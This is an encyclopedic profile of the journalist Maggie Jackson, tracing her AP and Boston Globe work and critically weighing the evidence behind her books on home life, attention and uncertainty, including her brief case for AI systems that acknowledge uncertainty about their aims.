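# Maggie Jackson: her journalism and her books on attention, uncertainty and AI

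## Her career as a reporter, columnist and speaker

Maggie Jackson is an American journalist and author who writes about how technology affects private life, attention and thought. She reported for the Associated Press, first from abroad and then on the workplace, and wrote a column in The Boston Globe. Her three books are *What's Happening to Home?* (2002), *Distracted* (2008, revised in 2018) and *Uncertain* (2023). In *Maggie Jackson*, a profile she wrote for the bookselling site AbeBooks, she names her subjects as home, attention and "the uncertain mind".

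Readers interested in AI mostly know Jackson through her third book, for which she visited robotics laboratories, and through her current public argument that engineers should build AI systems to be unsure of their aims and to say so. That argument concerns alignment, the task of getting an AI system to act as the people it serves want and intend. She writes about epistemic uncertainty, which means knowing that one does not know something that could in principle be known, as when a doctor sees that a patient's symptoms fit two illnesses and that a test would tell them apart. Jackson took up both subjects late, after many years of writing about jobs, families and gadgets.

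Most accounts of those years come from Jackson herself, her literary agency, or organisations promoting her talks or books. These accounts contain a lot of praise but few dates.

### From foreign news to the workplace

Jackson earned a BA at Yale and then a graduate degree in international politics, with Distinction, at the London School of Economics, according to Bard Graduate Center, a New York research institute where she later held a fellowship. Distinction is the top grade for a British master's degree and is presumably what she means by "highest honors" in *Maggie M. Jackson*, her profile on Innovation Women, a booking site for speakers.

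Jackson worked for the Associated Press news agency as a reporter in London and Tokyo, an editor on the foreign and business desks, and a national workplace columnist. The reference entry *Jackson, Maggie* lists these posts together, followed by the dates 1995 to 2001. The dates probably apply only to the column, since a Spirituality & Practice review of her first book gives them for that post alone. If so, she held the foreign postings and desk jobs before 1995, though none of her biographies dates them more closely.

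On Innovation Women, Jackson recalls reporting from Tokyo, Paris, the North Korean border and the back streets of London, and from pro-democracy demonstrations thick with tear gas. Sounds True's *Maggie Jackson*, a publisher's biography, describes her as an AP foreign correspondent in Asia and Europe.

Jackson's later subjects begin in her workplace column. She says that she became "one of the first journalists in the country to cover work-life issues", meaning the ways people fit a paid job around family and rest. Publishers Weekly's *Work & Family*, a review of Sue Shellenbarger's collected columns, records that Shellenbarger had been writing the "Work and Family" column in The Wall Street Journal since 1991. That was four years before Jackson's AP column started, so "one of the first" still holds, if loosely.

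### *What's Happening to Home?*

The AP column ended in 2001, and in February 2002 Sorin Books published the book that grew out of the same beat, subtitled *Balancing Work, Life, and Refuge in the Information Age*. *What's happening to the American home?*, a July 2002 article in The Christian Science Monitor, describes the incident behind the book. Jackson was putting her two young daughters to bed with a deadline waiting. When the stories and hugs ran on, she snapped at them to go to sleep because "Mommy has to finish her work." In the evenings a laptop, a fax machine and papers covered the dining-room table of her Manhattan apartment. She was puzzled that the devices that had freed people from the office were now tying them to their jobs at home.

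According to the Publishers Weekly review of *What's Happening to Home?*, Jackson explains that family life became intimate, and houses became private, only as paid work moved out of them. By the Industrial Age, people idealised the home as a sanctuary. Personal communications technology then undid the separation between home and work. Now that an employer or a client can reach someone in any room at any hour, each household has to set its own limits on who can get through, and keep adjusting them.

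Jackson described how work was moving into the home and much of home life was moving out. People with home offices could not get away from work, clients walked into what had been a private domain, and manufacturers profited from furniture designed to bring work into every part of the house. "Our innermost thoughts, our spiritual lives, and our social connections" were increasingly ending up in the office, she wrote in a passage that Spirituality & Practice quotes. People looked for refuge in second houses and turned their cars into portable homes, while business travellers made do with hotel rooms.

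She compared the result to a railroad station, with family members always arriving or leaving. She told The Christian Science Monitor that home had become a "base camp", a place to survive in without much time for closeness "or reflection or just thinking time". Her book was about houses and jobs, but the remark about thinking time anticipated her next one, *Distracted*, which is about the erosion of attention.

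Jackson also argued that busy families were "outsourcing domesticity" to cleaners, gardeners, home organisers and delivery services. She granted that this was convenient for those who could pay, but suspected that it weakened people's attachment to their homes. Most women now had jobs, and many no longer wanted to take on the domestic work, while many men still saw it as inferior. She concluded that both sexes had abandoned domesticity.

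She proposed modest remedies: men and women should share the upkeep of a house more equally, and families should do without television, pagers and instant messages between six and eight in the evening. She asked readers to keep the new mobility but defend some boundaries around it. She did not want to bring back the old arrangement ("Home is not a separate world, a Victorian island").

Publishers Weekly called the book "more a cultural study than a guidebook", and its material is mostly history and years of watching how Americans work. Such evidence can show that a change is under way, but it is poor at showing how large the change is. The review at Spirituality & Practice, for example, overstates how much time Americans spent at work. It says they were working 44 hours a week and were therefore spending most of their waking hours at their place of employment. At sixteen waking hours a day,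 44 hours is about two-fifths of the week's 112, so the statement holds only for the five working days.

Witold Rybczynski, a writer on housing who then taught urbanism at the University of Pennsylvania, raised a more interesting difficulty. He told The Christian Science Monitor that most professionals in nineteenth-century Europe lived above the workplace, as the banker did above the bank. If so, the home sealed off from work was a fairly short exception, and what Jackson saw in 2002 was in part a return to normal. Her argument can accommodate this, because she too treats the private home as the product of a particular period, but she needs to show how the new arrangement differs from the old one. The *Monitor* article supplies a difference, since the banker did not get up at three in the morning to check his e-mail. People can now be reached for work at home all night.

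Judi Casey, who directed the New England Work and Family Association, defended that reach, telling the same newspaper that some people like being able to work from ten until midnight. A laptop at home may let a parent keep the early evening free for bedtime stories. Much depends on who chooses the hours. A rule about the dinner hour mainly helps households that can ignore the boss until eight.

Devices were only part of the pressure on American homes. The average house had grown by 24 percent since 1985, to 2,080 square feet, while families had become smaller. The architect Sarah Susanka described a cycle in which people buy a bigger house to hold their possessions, work harder to pay for it, buy more with the money and run out of room again. If she is right, some of the work people did at home was needed to pay for the house itself, and switching off the pager would not have changed that.

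*Maggie Jackson*, the biography from her literary agency, InkWell Management, presents the book as the first to explore the fate of home in the digital age. When the book was new, the *Monitor* reporter placed Jackson among "a scattering of authors, architects, and social observers" who were rethinking the idea of home. The book can safely be called early, but the agency's claim that it was first is best read as publicity.

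### The Boston Globe and public radio

Jackson continued to cover work-life issues at The Boston Globe, where she wrote the column "Balancing Acts". Its dates have to be inferred. Nieman Reports' *Maggie Jackson*, an author's note from the time of *Distracted*, says in the present tense that she writes the column and gives June 2008 as the book's publication date. North Coast Journal's *Distracted*, a review of the book, also calls her a Globe columnist. Modern Reformation's *Maggie Jackson*, a note accompanying a May 2013 article, calls her a former Globe columnist.

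The column was therefore running in 2008, when Jackson published her case that Americans were losing the ability to pay attention, and had probably stopped by the spring of 2013. The 2013 date is uncertain because a magazine can rewrite an author's note long after publishing the article. The column's start date is even less clear. VoiceAmerica's *Maggie Jackson* describes her as a "former longtime columnist", which suggests she wrote it for years rather than months. Bard Graduate Center calls her a "contributing columnist", which usually means a regular freelancer.

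Her best-known radio work was a National Public Radio segment on the lack of labor protections for child newspaper carriers. It made her a finalist for a Hillman Prize, according to Mars Hill Audio's *Maggie M. Jackson*, the fullest of her biographies. The Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal statute on wages and child labor, exempts people who deliver newspapers to consumers. The Sidney Hillman Foundation gives its prizes for reporting that "exposes social and economic injustice and leads to meaningful public policy change", according to Hillman Foundation's *Clear It with Sidney*. Mars Hill Audio gives no year for the segment and does not say whether any change in policy followed. The shorter biographies omit the nomination, so the claim rests on a single promotional page, though it is specific and the foundation could easily contradict it.

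The same biography lists her media awards from the Work-Life Council of the Conference Board, a business research group, from the Massachusetts Psychological Association and from the Women's Press Club of New York, but gives no dates. *Distracted* later won the 2020 Dorothy Lee Award for Outstanding Scholarship in the Ecology of Culture, twelve years after its first edition and two years after the revised one.

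### Fellowships and talks

Jackson has held several visiting posts. In 2014 she was Scholar-in-Residence at the Center for Art in Wood in Philadelphia, now the Museum for Art in Wood. In 2016 she was a visiting fellow at Bard Graduate Center, which studies decorative arts, design history and material culture. Both are unusual hosts for a critic of digital life, and her biographies don't mention a project at either. One plausible link, though only a guess, is her first book, which drew partly on furniture to describe a change in American culture.

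The other two posts are undated. She was a Journalism Fellow in Child and Family Policy at the University of Maryland. That subject is close to those of her column and the newspaper-carrier story. She has also been an affiliate of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in Palo Alto, California, but Mars Hill Audio does not say what that role involved.

Over the same years, she was turning from columns to longer essays. She contributed to the anthologies *The Digital Divide* (2011) and *The State of the American Mind* (2015). Four years before *Uncertain*, she wrote the foreword to *Living with Robots* (2019), a scholarly collection on the psychological and social effects of robotics.

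Jackson earns part of her living from speaking. Her profile on Innovation Women says that she generally charges a fee, with exceptions, and lists her topics as AI, attention, distraction, polarization and uncertainty. On June 25, 2008, the month *Distracted* came out, she argued on the New York public radio station WNYC that small interruptions add up to a danger for civilisation. WNYC's *Maggie Jackson* page also lists an appearance on January 3, 2024, about embracing uncertainty.

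The McAnulty College at Duquesne University in Pittsburgh chose *Distracted* as its common reading for the year, and Jackson lectured there on November 7 to a standing-room-only crowd. Duquesne University's *‘Distracted’ Author Tackles Technology vs. Humans* doesn't give the year, but the visit was probably before the book's 2018 revision, since the college read it under its original subtitle. "Are we expecting too much from our technology?" Jackson asked, and she told the audience, "Tools matter; humans matter more." Winners of a student essay contest led the questions afterwards, including Shannon Small, whose essay was titled "Living Connected to Oneself, Others and One's Cellphone—Yes, Maggie Jackson, It Is Possible."

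Jackson discussed *Uncertain* on Talks at Google's *Ep504* (2024), a 34-minute podcast episode released on December 3 of that year. By then, AI had become part of the advertising. The episode description asks why "AI's top leaders see uncertainty as the key to keeping humanity safe", which assumes that AI's leaders as a group hold a view that only some researchers hold.

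## Distracted: her argument about attention

*Distracted* (2008) grew out of the same reporting as Jackson's Globe column. She had watched laptops and cellphones spread through working life. Public talk about them was utopian at the time, she told Rob Hopkins in *Maggie Jackson on ‘Distracted’ and the fragmentation of attention*, and anyone who mentioned a drawback risked being called a Luddite. After writing about the home, she turned to what a life full of such devices does to the mind. Jackson argues that the way we live is eroding "our capacity for deep, sustained, perceptive attention", and she feared that this would lead to the dark age of the book's original subtitle, *The Erosion of Attention and the Coming Dark Age*.

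Jackson divides attention into three skills, which she illustrates with a garden in *Fighting a War Against Distraction* (2008), a New York Times column she shared with Marci Alboher. Awareness lets a visitor notice the garden, focus lets them single out a flower, and executive attention lets them plan and decide. The scheme comes from neuroscience, chiefly the work of Michael Posner of the University of Oregon, who assigns each skill to its own network of brain areas and calls the three alerting, orienting and executive control.

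Jackson's argument depends on this division between kinds of attention. People are born to notice whatever is new, which helps them survive, and a ringing phone or a fresh headline sets off the same reflex. Someone who responds to every ping uses plenty of attention but has little left for the executive kind, which keeps long-term goals in view.

Jackson traces modern distraction to the telegraph, the railway and the cinema, which changed people's experience of distance and time more than a century ago. In a reading list for the New York Society Library, *Maggie Jackson on The Road to Distraction*, she describes telegraph operators who flirted and even married over the wire, and calls them the first people to have virtual relationships. She also attributes some of the modern reverence for multitasking to the efficiency expert Frederick W. Taylor, who advised factories to break work into interchangeable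 parts. In her view, computers and phones intensified habits that had been forming for generations.

*A Crucial Era for Humanity*, Chris Smith's review for a Christian book journal, describes how the book builds on this history. Virtual life distorts people's sense of space, multitasking their sense of time, and constant travel their sense of place. People then turn to substitutes: surveillance technology, torrents of digital information in place of books, and robots that offer a kind of company.

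### What she thinks is at stake

Jackson argues that turning information into knowledge takes quiet and a willingness to wrestle with a problem. In a 2013 interview with Modern Reformation, she cited research suggesting that people who learn while multitasking rely on parts of the brain that handle automatic behaviour. A student who crams this way may get an A the next day but be unable to apply the material to anything new. She called the cumulative effect of such homework "astonishingly dangerous", a strong conclusion to base on one study.

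She makes a similar case about intimacy. A person who checks e-mail during a conversation tells the other person, "You aren't worth my time." She argues that people have more contacts than before, but shallower ones. The book's introduction, as quoted in a PopMatters review, reports that a quarter of Americans have no close confidant, more than double the share twenty years earlier. However, the sociologist Claude Fischer argued in 2009 that the apparent rise was probably an artefact of the survey.

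Jackson's third worry is about culture, and she applied it to journalism in an article for Nieman Reports. She begins with a driver who sped past her on a Detroit highway with a magazine propped beside his steering wheel. She then describes a study commissioned by the Associated Press, her former employer. Ethnographers followed 18 people aged 18 to 34 for several days and found that they took in news in short pieces, almost always while doing something else. The participants wanted more depth, but when the headlines wore them down, they tended to stop looking for news and let it come to them. Jackson feared "new forms of ignorance" among people who have plenty of information but don't try to understand it. She thought journalists were at risk too, as newsrooms took up Twitter-style reporting.

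The article also cites a national test in which only half of college students could judge whether a website was objective. This is worrying, but it does not show that students had become worse at it, and the article does not compare the 18 news readers with an earlier generation. Much of the evidence in *Distracted* has the same weakness. It describes how people behaved around 2008, but showing an "erosion" of attention would require evidence of change over time.

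Jackson uses "dark age" in a milder sense than the phrase suggests. She told Modern Reformation that past dark ages were often inventive, and gave the medieval compass and university as examples. She defines them by "cultural forgetting", a phrase she takes from the urban thinker Jane Jacobs, in which people could not manage their information or preserve their heritage. Jackson placed her own society "on the cusp" of such a period. On this definition, new gadgets are no evidence against a dark age. But she offers no measure of how much a culture has forgotten, so it is hard to see what evidence would count against one.

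### Two figures from one company

Two figures seem to strengthen Jackson's argument. She wrote in the New York Times that the average knowledge worker switches tasks every three minutes and, once distracted, takes nearly half an hour to resume the original task. She credited both to Gloria Mark of the University of California, Irvine, who studies how people use computers.

The first comes from González and Mark's 2004 conference paper, *Constant, Constant, Multi-tasking Craziness*. A researcher sat behind each of 14 members of one team at an investment management company for about three days and timed everything they did to the second. The study counted any unbroken use of one device, or any one conversation, as an "event". Excluding formal meetings, lunch and other personal time, events lasted 3 minutes 8 seconds on average.

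By this measure, an analyst who closes a spreadsheet to phone a colleague about it has switched. González and Mark therefore also grouped the events into projects, and found that people stayed with a project for about 12 minutes at a stretch. They wrote that switching between events is "not challenging per se" and that the problem is probably switching between projects. Jackson's wording was fair, since González and Mark themselves wrote of three minutes "on a task" in their summary. But the 12-minute figure is the relevant one for her argument, because she is concerned with broken trains of thought.

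The half-hour figure comes from a follow-up study at the same company. Mark, Gonzalez and Harris added ten people from a second team in *No Task Left Behind* (2005), for a total of 24. Interruptions cut short 57 percent of the stretches people spent on a project. The workers returned to 77 percent of the interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 25 minutes 26 seconds.

That is the time that passed before they went back, though people easily misread it as the time they needed to recover their concentration. In between, they worked on an average of 2.26 other projects. Since people usually spent about 11 minutes on a project, this other work accounts for the whole 25 minutes. The times varied enormously, with a standard deviation of almost 55 minutes. A few long absences must have pulled up the average, and a typical return was probably much quicker.

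After enlarging the sample to 36 people, Mark herself told Gallup that they took 23 minutes 15 seconds to resume interrupted work, "which I guess is not so long". She did find that some workers forgot where they had been and repeated tests they had already run. In an experiment she described in *The Challenges of Multitasking* (2008), people she interrupted while they answered e-mail finished faster than people she left alone, not counting the time spent on the interruptions. But they wrote less and reported more stress, frustration and time pressure. The harm she measured was mostly strain, which supports Jackson's claim that interrupted employees feel more pressured.

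Neither study could show that attention had eroded, because neither compared its workers with similar workers from an earlier period. Henry Mintzberg had already described the fragmented days of chief executives around 1970, before e-mail.

Later work does show a change. Mark told Cara Capuano in a 2023 podcast that people spent about two and a half minutes on a screen before switching in 2003, 75 seconds in 2012 and 47 seconds in more recent studies. She dated those studies to 2016–2020 in an interview with Robyn Schelenz. Other researchers got averages of 44 and 50 seconds. Observers used stopwatches for the first figure and logging software recorded the recent ones, so some of the drop may come from finer measurement, but it is too large to dismiss. Jackson was right about the direction of change in people's behavior, but she has less support on their capacity to focus. Mark told National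 Geographic that the shorter times reflect how often people break off in daily life, not a permanent loss of the ability to focus.

### Remedies

If people have kept the capacity to pay attention, practice and better surroundings ought to help, and Jackson ends the book hoping for a "renaissance of attention". She gives examples from workplaces, such as I.B.M.'s "Think Fridays", when employees cut back on e-mail and meetings, and the quiet rooms without network connections that other firms set aside. She also reports that eight weeks of meditation improved focus in 17 novices, and that Posner's computer-based training improved executive attention in six-year-olds. But Smith found little specific guidance in the book on how to regain these skills.

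The boldest claim about such training is that it raises intelligence. Rosario Rueda, Posner and colleagues reported in 2005 that four- and six-year-olds who trained for five days did better on intelligence tests than children who had no attention training. But in 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme pooled 87 publications on training working memory, a skill closely tied to executive attention, and found no convincing gain in intelligence when the comparison group had also been given something to do. People improved at tasks like the ones they had practised, but not reliably at others. This is consistent with Jackson's more modest point that attention responds to practice, but the claim that a few days of computer training can make a child more intelligent lacks good support.

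### Objections and her replies

Publishers Weekly called *Distracted* "richly detailed and passionately argued" and liked its history of ideas about attention. PopMatters gave it eight out of ten, mainly because Jackson was fair to the benefits of technology. Both reviewers also thought the book included too much material. PopMatters complained about five pages on the anatomy of the eye, while Publishers Weekly objected to a cultural history of the fork and to weak parallels, such as the one between telegraph romances and online dating. Publishers Weekly added that, for a book about digital life, the research was "largely mired in the previous century". This focus follows from Jackson's decision to trace distraction to the telegraph age, but it left her with less to say about the internet of 2008.

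The North Coast Journal's reviewer thought Jackson went "over the top at times" and reported that Wired disliked the book, without fully explaining why. *Digital Drama*, a hostile review in The Smart Set in August 2009, called her introduction hysterical and took her to be predicting the collapse of civilisation. Jackson is more measured in interviews. "Nothing in my book spells Luddite," she told OpEdNews in 2009, and four years later she said it was still unclear whether a dark age or a renaissance lay ahead. But the hostile review had some basis in the text, since the introduction says that the parallels with past dark ages are "clear and multiplying".

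The Smart Set also argued that Jackson mistakes private failings for cultural ones. On this view, children who ignore their parents for a screen need better manners, and adults who play games all night need self-discipline. The reviewer had moved from Chicago to Berlin with her work on her laptop and was glad of it. Jackson answers in the Modern Reformation interview that a culture teaches people what to admire. People reward distraction when they assume that an executive hurrying along with his head down over a BlackBerry is successful, or that the first child with a hand up is the cleverest. This is a good reply in that it explains why self-discipline might be hard to acquire, but it does not show that most people are worse off.

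*The myth of the concentration oasis*, a 2009 post on the blog Mind Hacks, raised a more damaging objection, that long spells of undisturbed focus were a brief exception in parts of the Western world. The blogger, who lived in Medellín, Colombia, described families in neighbourhoods without electricity. They watch the cooking pot because they have no timer, wash clothes by hand, listen for street vendors and mind several small children, often while running a business from the same building. These parents cannot take a break from a toddler the way an office worker can switch off e-mail for an hour. The blogger argued that everyone lived like this until about a hundred years ago.

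Jackson replied in the comments that she did not believe in a lost age of concentration either. She rejected unbroken single-tasking as an "Industrial Age vision of attention" and agreed that people need to skim and juggle. But she complained that wealthy societies had come to rely on those skills so heavily that they were losing the time and space for reflection and deep reading. Another commenter, signing as Nick, argued that peace is also an anomaly in history, yet nobody prefers war because it is normal.

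Both replies work, but they change the claim. If undisturbed focus was always rare, Jackson is defending a recent and unevenly shared achievement, and "erosion" describes the experience of a fairly small group over a fairly short time. That claim is easier to support than the subtitle. She was less convincing when Modern Reformation asked about similar fears over Gutenberg's press. She granted that every technology has drawbacks and benefits and that Plato had worried about writing, then said that the point was to recognize today's challenges. She did not really explain why those should prove worse than the ones Plato feared.

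### The 2018 edition

The edition published ten years later dropped "dark age" from its cover and took the subtitle *Reclaiming Our Focus in a World of Lost Attention*. Mary Rose MacDonald (2018) found the talk of reclaiming focus refreshing after the laments of the first edition. The public mood had also changed. In a new preface, Jackson describes anger at Facebook, Google and other companies, and credits Tristan Harris, a former Google employee, with exposing how designers use unpredictable rewards, urgent notifications and autoplaying video to keep people hooked.

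Jackson argues that neither a "digital detox" nor a blocking app can solve the problem of distraction. Sixty-five percent of American adults thought that unplugging now and then was good for their mental health, but fewer than a third of those did it. When researchers asked a thousand students in ten countries to go a day without media, most failed, some within half an hour. Jackson interviewed University of Maryland students who had taken part in a pilot for that project, and found that silence and solitude unnerved them. She concludes that people who step away from their devices discover that distraction is also "within". Relying on software, she argues, only avoids the work of learning to manage one's own attention. Her daughter made the same point at eleven, when her school put a blocking app called "Self-Control" on every child's laptop and she told Jackson that it was "not really self-control".

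The evidence shows only that people find it hard to unplug, not that unplugging does no good. Many of the Maryland students said that they studied more attentively and felt more productive during their day offline. Jackson bases her case against apps largely on her daughter's remark, and acknowledges that devices can support people's own efforts if they treat them as tools. Mark's research already offered better evidence for distraction "within". In the 2005 study, which predates the iPhone, people interrupted their own work about as often as someone or something else interrupted them.

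This revised edition won the Dorothy Lee Award from the Media Ecology Association, whose *2020 MEA Awards* (2020) lists it under its new subtitle. The association gave its main book prize that year to Tiffany Shlain's *24/6*, which recommends unplugging one day a week.

According to publicity for Jackson, *Distracted* also helped inspire Google's digital well-being initiative. Google announced those tools in May 2018, a few months before the new edition came out, so any influence must have come from the original text. The claim is best treated as promotional. Harris's influence is better documented. In 2013, while still at Google, he circulated a slide presentation urging his colleagues to minimise distraction.

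## Uncertain: her case for not knowing

After *Distracted*, Jackson planned a book on the kinds of thinking people need in a hurried age, with uncertainty as its opening chapter. She expected to get past the subject quickly. In *Maggie Jackson—Uncertain*, an account for the National Association of Science Writers, she says she had assumed that being unsure was "just a hurdle to overcome" on the way to an answer. Then she found recent research linking it to curiosity, creativity and resilience, and the chapter became the book. She told Vox's Sean Illing in *Why we fear uncertainty* (2024) that she had come to the topic "reluctantly, to be honest."

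Prometheus published *Uncertain: The Wisdom and Wonder of Being Unsure* on November 7, 2023. Jackson had interviewed hundreds of people and done research in three countries. The Iowa City Public Library's catalogue entry lists eight chapters, which move from expertise and memory through political tolerance and teamwork to poverty and robots that can signal when they are uncertain. Each chapter covers a form of what Jackson calls "uncertainty-in-action", a way of putting doubt to use. In a passage that Kristin Clarke quotes for Authorlink, Jackson makes the general claim that uncertainty "plays an essential role in higher-order thinking".

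### Uncertainty and fear

Jackson writes about epistemic uncertainty, the kind that learning more can resolve. Aleatory uncertainty lies in the world itself, so no amount of study will tell a gambler how a fair die will fall. Her wording blurs this distinction a little. In *The surprising thing that helps you cope with change*, a 2023 CNN essay, she describes epistemic uncertainty as an "uneasy sense of not-knowing" that comes with anything murky or new. That is a feeling more than a judgement, and people can have it about a die as easily as about a diagnosis. Most of what she says about the brain concerns this feeling.

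Her explanation starts with the predictions people rely on to get through the day, such as that the bathroom is where it was yesterday and the driveway hasn't moved. When one of these predictions is wrong, the brain registers a "prediction error" and a mild stress response follows. The heart speeds up, the palms sweat, and the brain releases norepinephrine, a chemical messenger that makes it more receptive to new information. Working memory, which holds facts in mind while a person uses them, also improves. Joseph Kable, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told her that uncertainty "plays a role in setting up the brain to learn".

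Jackson is less consistent about attention, the subject of her previous book. She wrote in *My 3 Greatest Revelations* (2023) that a person's focus "tends to widen" in this state, but told Tami Simon of Sounds True that it "sharpens". These are different effects, though either might help, depending on the task.

Jackson calls the response to uncertainty "good stress" and contrasts it with fear, when, she says, the brain's higher networks begin to shut down and a person goes into survival mode. Simon was not sure people can keep the two apart, because in her experience fear "hijacks" the alert state almost at once. Jackson replied that a speaker who starts worrying about her bonus has stopped paying attention to the room and should turn her mind back to the talk. She added that people perform better when they know this kind of stress is useful. If so, how people interpret a racing heart partly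 determines whether it helps them, and uncertainty and fear are less separate in the body than Jackson suggests.

Her best evidence is a 2016 experiment by Robb Rutledge of Yale and colleagues. Volunteers looked at pictures of rocks and guessed which ones hid snakes. They could earn money by working out the game's hidden patterns, but got a mild shock whenever a snake appeared, even if they guessed correctly. The game was most stressful when the rules changed. People whose stress most closely followed the level of uncertainty made the most accurate guesses.

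This is consistent with her claim but doesn't prove it. Players who quickly noticed a change in the rules would probably feel more stress at that moment and guess better afterwards, even if the stress didn't help them. The successful players' stress also fell when the game became stable, so the result doesn't show that constant stress is useful.

### Tolerance of uncertainty

Some people bear this unease better than others. Psychologists treat tolerance of uncertainty as a personality trait and measure it with questionnaires that ask whether people agree with statements such as "I should be able to organize everything in advance." In a book excerpt that Nautilus published in November 2023, Jackson traces the idea to Else Frenkel-Brunswik, a Berkeley psychologist who was looking for the roots of authoritarianism after the Second World War. Frenkel-Brunswik showed people a series of drawings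 in which a cat gradually turned into a dog. Some stuck to their first answer until the series was nearly over, which she put down to "a preference to escape into whatever seems definite". Jackson warns against reading too much politics into the trait, since its link with conservatism is weak.

Much of Jackson's case for resilience depends on tolerance of uncertainty. Her New York Times essay "How to Thrive in an Uncertain World", which Bownds excerpted in *Tolerance of uncertainly as a key to resilience* (2024), calls learning to lean into uncertainty "a promising antidote to mental distress". Her main example in both essays is a study of young adults led by Stephanie Gorka at Ohio State University. Those who had scored higher on intolerance of uncertainty before the pandemic struggled more at its peak. The pandemic cannot have caused the scores, since they were recorded before it began.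 But people who hate uncertainty may be more anxious in general, and anxious people were likely to have a hard time in 2020 however they felt about uncertainty.

Treatment studies come closer to showing cause. Therapists ask anxious patients to try small uncertainties, such as ordering a new dish or answering the phone without caller ID, and to compare what happens with the disaster they had predicted. Jackson reports that these exercises relieve generalized anxiety disorder and that researchers have also tried the approach with people who have multiple sclerosis. She also quotes the physician-scientist Paul Han, who warns, "We don't have a home-run magic bullet for this." The therapy is good evidence that dreading the unknown does harm, but it doesn't establish the larger claim in her subtitle, that being unsure is beneficial.

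Jackson also suspects that phones are making people less tolerant of uncertainty, because instant answers deprive them of practice at not knowing. She cites Nicholas Carleton of the University of Regina, who pooled data from 1999 to 2014 and found that intolerance of uncertainty rose alongside smartphone and internet use. Many other things changed over those years, so the correlation justifies further research but is weak evidence that phones are the cause.

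### Experts and dissenters

In a Toronto operating room, Jackson watched one of Canada's leading surgeons remove half of a patient's liver while telling a junior colleague to go faster. Partway through, the room fell silent because he thought he had cut the bile duct. He had not made the near-lethal error he feared, but Jackson thought the scare showed the limits of the "routine expert", who recognises a familiar problem and applies the familiar solution. In *The Wisdom of Uncertainty*, an episode of the podcast Everything Happens, she contrasted him with "adaptive" experts, who spend even longer than novices assessing a messy new problem. They consider several explanations and test them before committing to one, sometimes within a few minutes.

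The operation makes a good story, but nobody knows whether a more hesitant surgeon would have avoided the scare. The finding about adaptive experts is more useful, but the extra time they take may be a result of their expertise rather than its cause, since someone who knows more can think of more things to check.

Her example of doubt in groups is the NASA team that put the rovers on Mars. After the team nearly lost one of its robots to a software problem, managers introduced a "listening ritual". At the end of every meeting, whether of two people or 200, the manager running it asked if anyone did not understand or wanted to disagree. The team treated anyone who spoke up, even an intern, as an asset. Jackson told Simon that the point of airing differences was to find out what the group did not know.

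She goes further in *Making Uncertainty your Friend with Maggie Jackson* (How to be Awesome at Your Job, 2023), where she says that a dissenting opinion improves a group's performance even when it is wrong. A mistaken dissenter can't have supplied the right answer, so this suggests that the disagreement itself helps. Jackson thinks it jolts people out of complacency and makes them unsure. She says studies have found that dissent helps in juries, supreme courts and financial trading. She also cites Everest expeditions, where teams with varied knowledge but a strong all-for-one spirit were more likely to suffer a death. But she gives no sample sizes or measures of the benefit, and the Everest result concerns people who kept quiet rather than people who spoke up and were wrong.

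The case she describes most fully also fits the claim poorly. The legal department of an energy company was about to adopt flexible working when one executive objected that people would lose the knowledge they shared over morning coffee. His bosses were angry, but later that day a younger colleague offered to build an online platform for sharing that knowledge. The consultant Cali Williams Yost told Jackson that the executive was wrong to oppose the plan but right that something was missing, so his objection included a useful observation as well as a bad conclusion.

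To test Jackson's explanation that uncertainty produces the gain, researchers would need a dissenter with nothing useful to add and a measure of how sure the other members felt before and after. Otherwise, the gain might come from a longer discussion in which people mention facts they had kept to themselves. Jackson herself says that dissent brings out such facts. Her advice to invite disagreement is sensible under either explanation.

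### Quiet rest

Jackson also counts rest and daydreaming as forms of uncertainty-in-action, because a mind without a task can sort what it has learned and ask what-if questions. She reports that people who pause quietly for as little as six minutes after learning something can remember "roughly one-fifth more" than people who start a new task right away.

The research behind this is careful. Dewar, Alber and colleagues (2014), in *Boosting Long-Term Memory via Wakeful Rest*, read a list of 15 common nouns to 70 healthy people aged 61 to 87 and asked them to recall the words. Half then sat quietly in a darkened room for ten minutes while the others looked for differences between pairs of pictures. Everyone then did the picture puzzle for five minutes before a surprise test. Both groups had initially recalled about six words, but the rested group retained significantly more of them on the surprise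 test and a week later. A gain of a fifth on six words is roughly one word.

People might have been rehearsing the words in the dark, so Dewar and colleagues ran a second experiment with 30 invented names, such as "phiefnierds", that nobody could recall unprompted. Participants only had to say whether they had heard each name before. After 15 minutes, rested people answered correctly 71 percent of the time and the puzzle group 63 percent, and a similar gap remained after a week. Most of the advantage came from rested people being less likely to say they had heard names that were not on the list.

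But the effect depends heavily on who is resting. *Should we all just take 10?* (Parra, Zhang and Radvansky, 2026) combined 142 results from 51 studies and found that rest helped patients with memory disorders more than healthy people, and older adults more than younger ones. Many studies of healthy young adults found no significant benefit. The six-minute figure is particularly doubtful. In an earlier experiment described by Parra and colleagues, six quiet minutes before a distracting task helped patients with mild cognitive impairment but not comparable healthy people. In another study, summarised in *Factors modulating the effects of waking rest on memory*, five minutes' rest helped six- and seven-year-olds but not adults. And most experiments compare rest with a distracting task, as *Resting after learning or repeating the learned?* points out, so they don't show whether a student should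 rest or go over the material again.

Even where the effect is solid, it has little to do with Jackson's thesis. Dewar and colleagues attribute it to consolidation, an automatic process that strengthens memories over time. The people in the dark room were not puzzling over a question or noticing the limits of their knowledge, and they did not expect another test. A person can rest without being unsure of anything, so the experiments support her advice to slow down, which she had already given in *Distracted*, more than her case for uncertainty.

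### Reviews and objections

Reviewers mostly liked the book. Dorian Gossy, reviewing *Uncertain* for *Library Journal*, called Jackson "a good storyteller" and recommended it to people interested in psychology, management or the philosophy of science. Readers on Goodreads were more divided. Just over half of about 200 ratings gave it four or five stars. One reviewer gave up after two chapters, tired of descriptions of scientists' blue eyes and hats.

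Jackson argues that people can cultivate doubt and still make decisions. She told Simon that "none of what I'm saying is about remaining in limbo", and she often adds that the pause may last only minutes. Her best evidence is a study of German chief executives during the European Union's eastward expansion. More than a quarter of them could not say whether it would be good or bad for their companies. A year later, the executives who had been sure either way had done little, while the ambivalent ones had opened factories, developed products and asked more people for their opinions. This suggests that doubt need not stop people from acting, but the ambivalent executives may have run companies with more both to gain and to lose, which would have given them good reason to be unsure and to act.

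Jackson gives less help on when to stop deliberating. She also acknowledges that executives who pause over a new problem in public seem less competent than those who answer at once. She thinks people should change what they admire in a leader, but until they do, a manager who follows her advice may lose standing.

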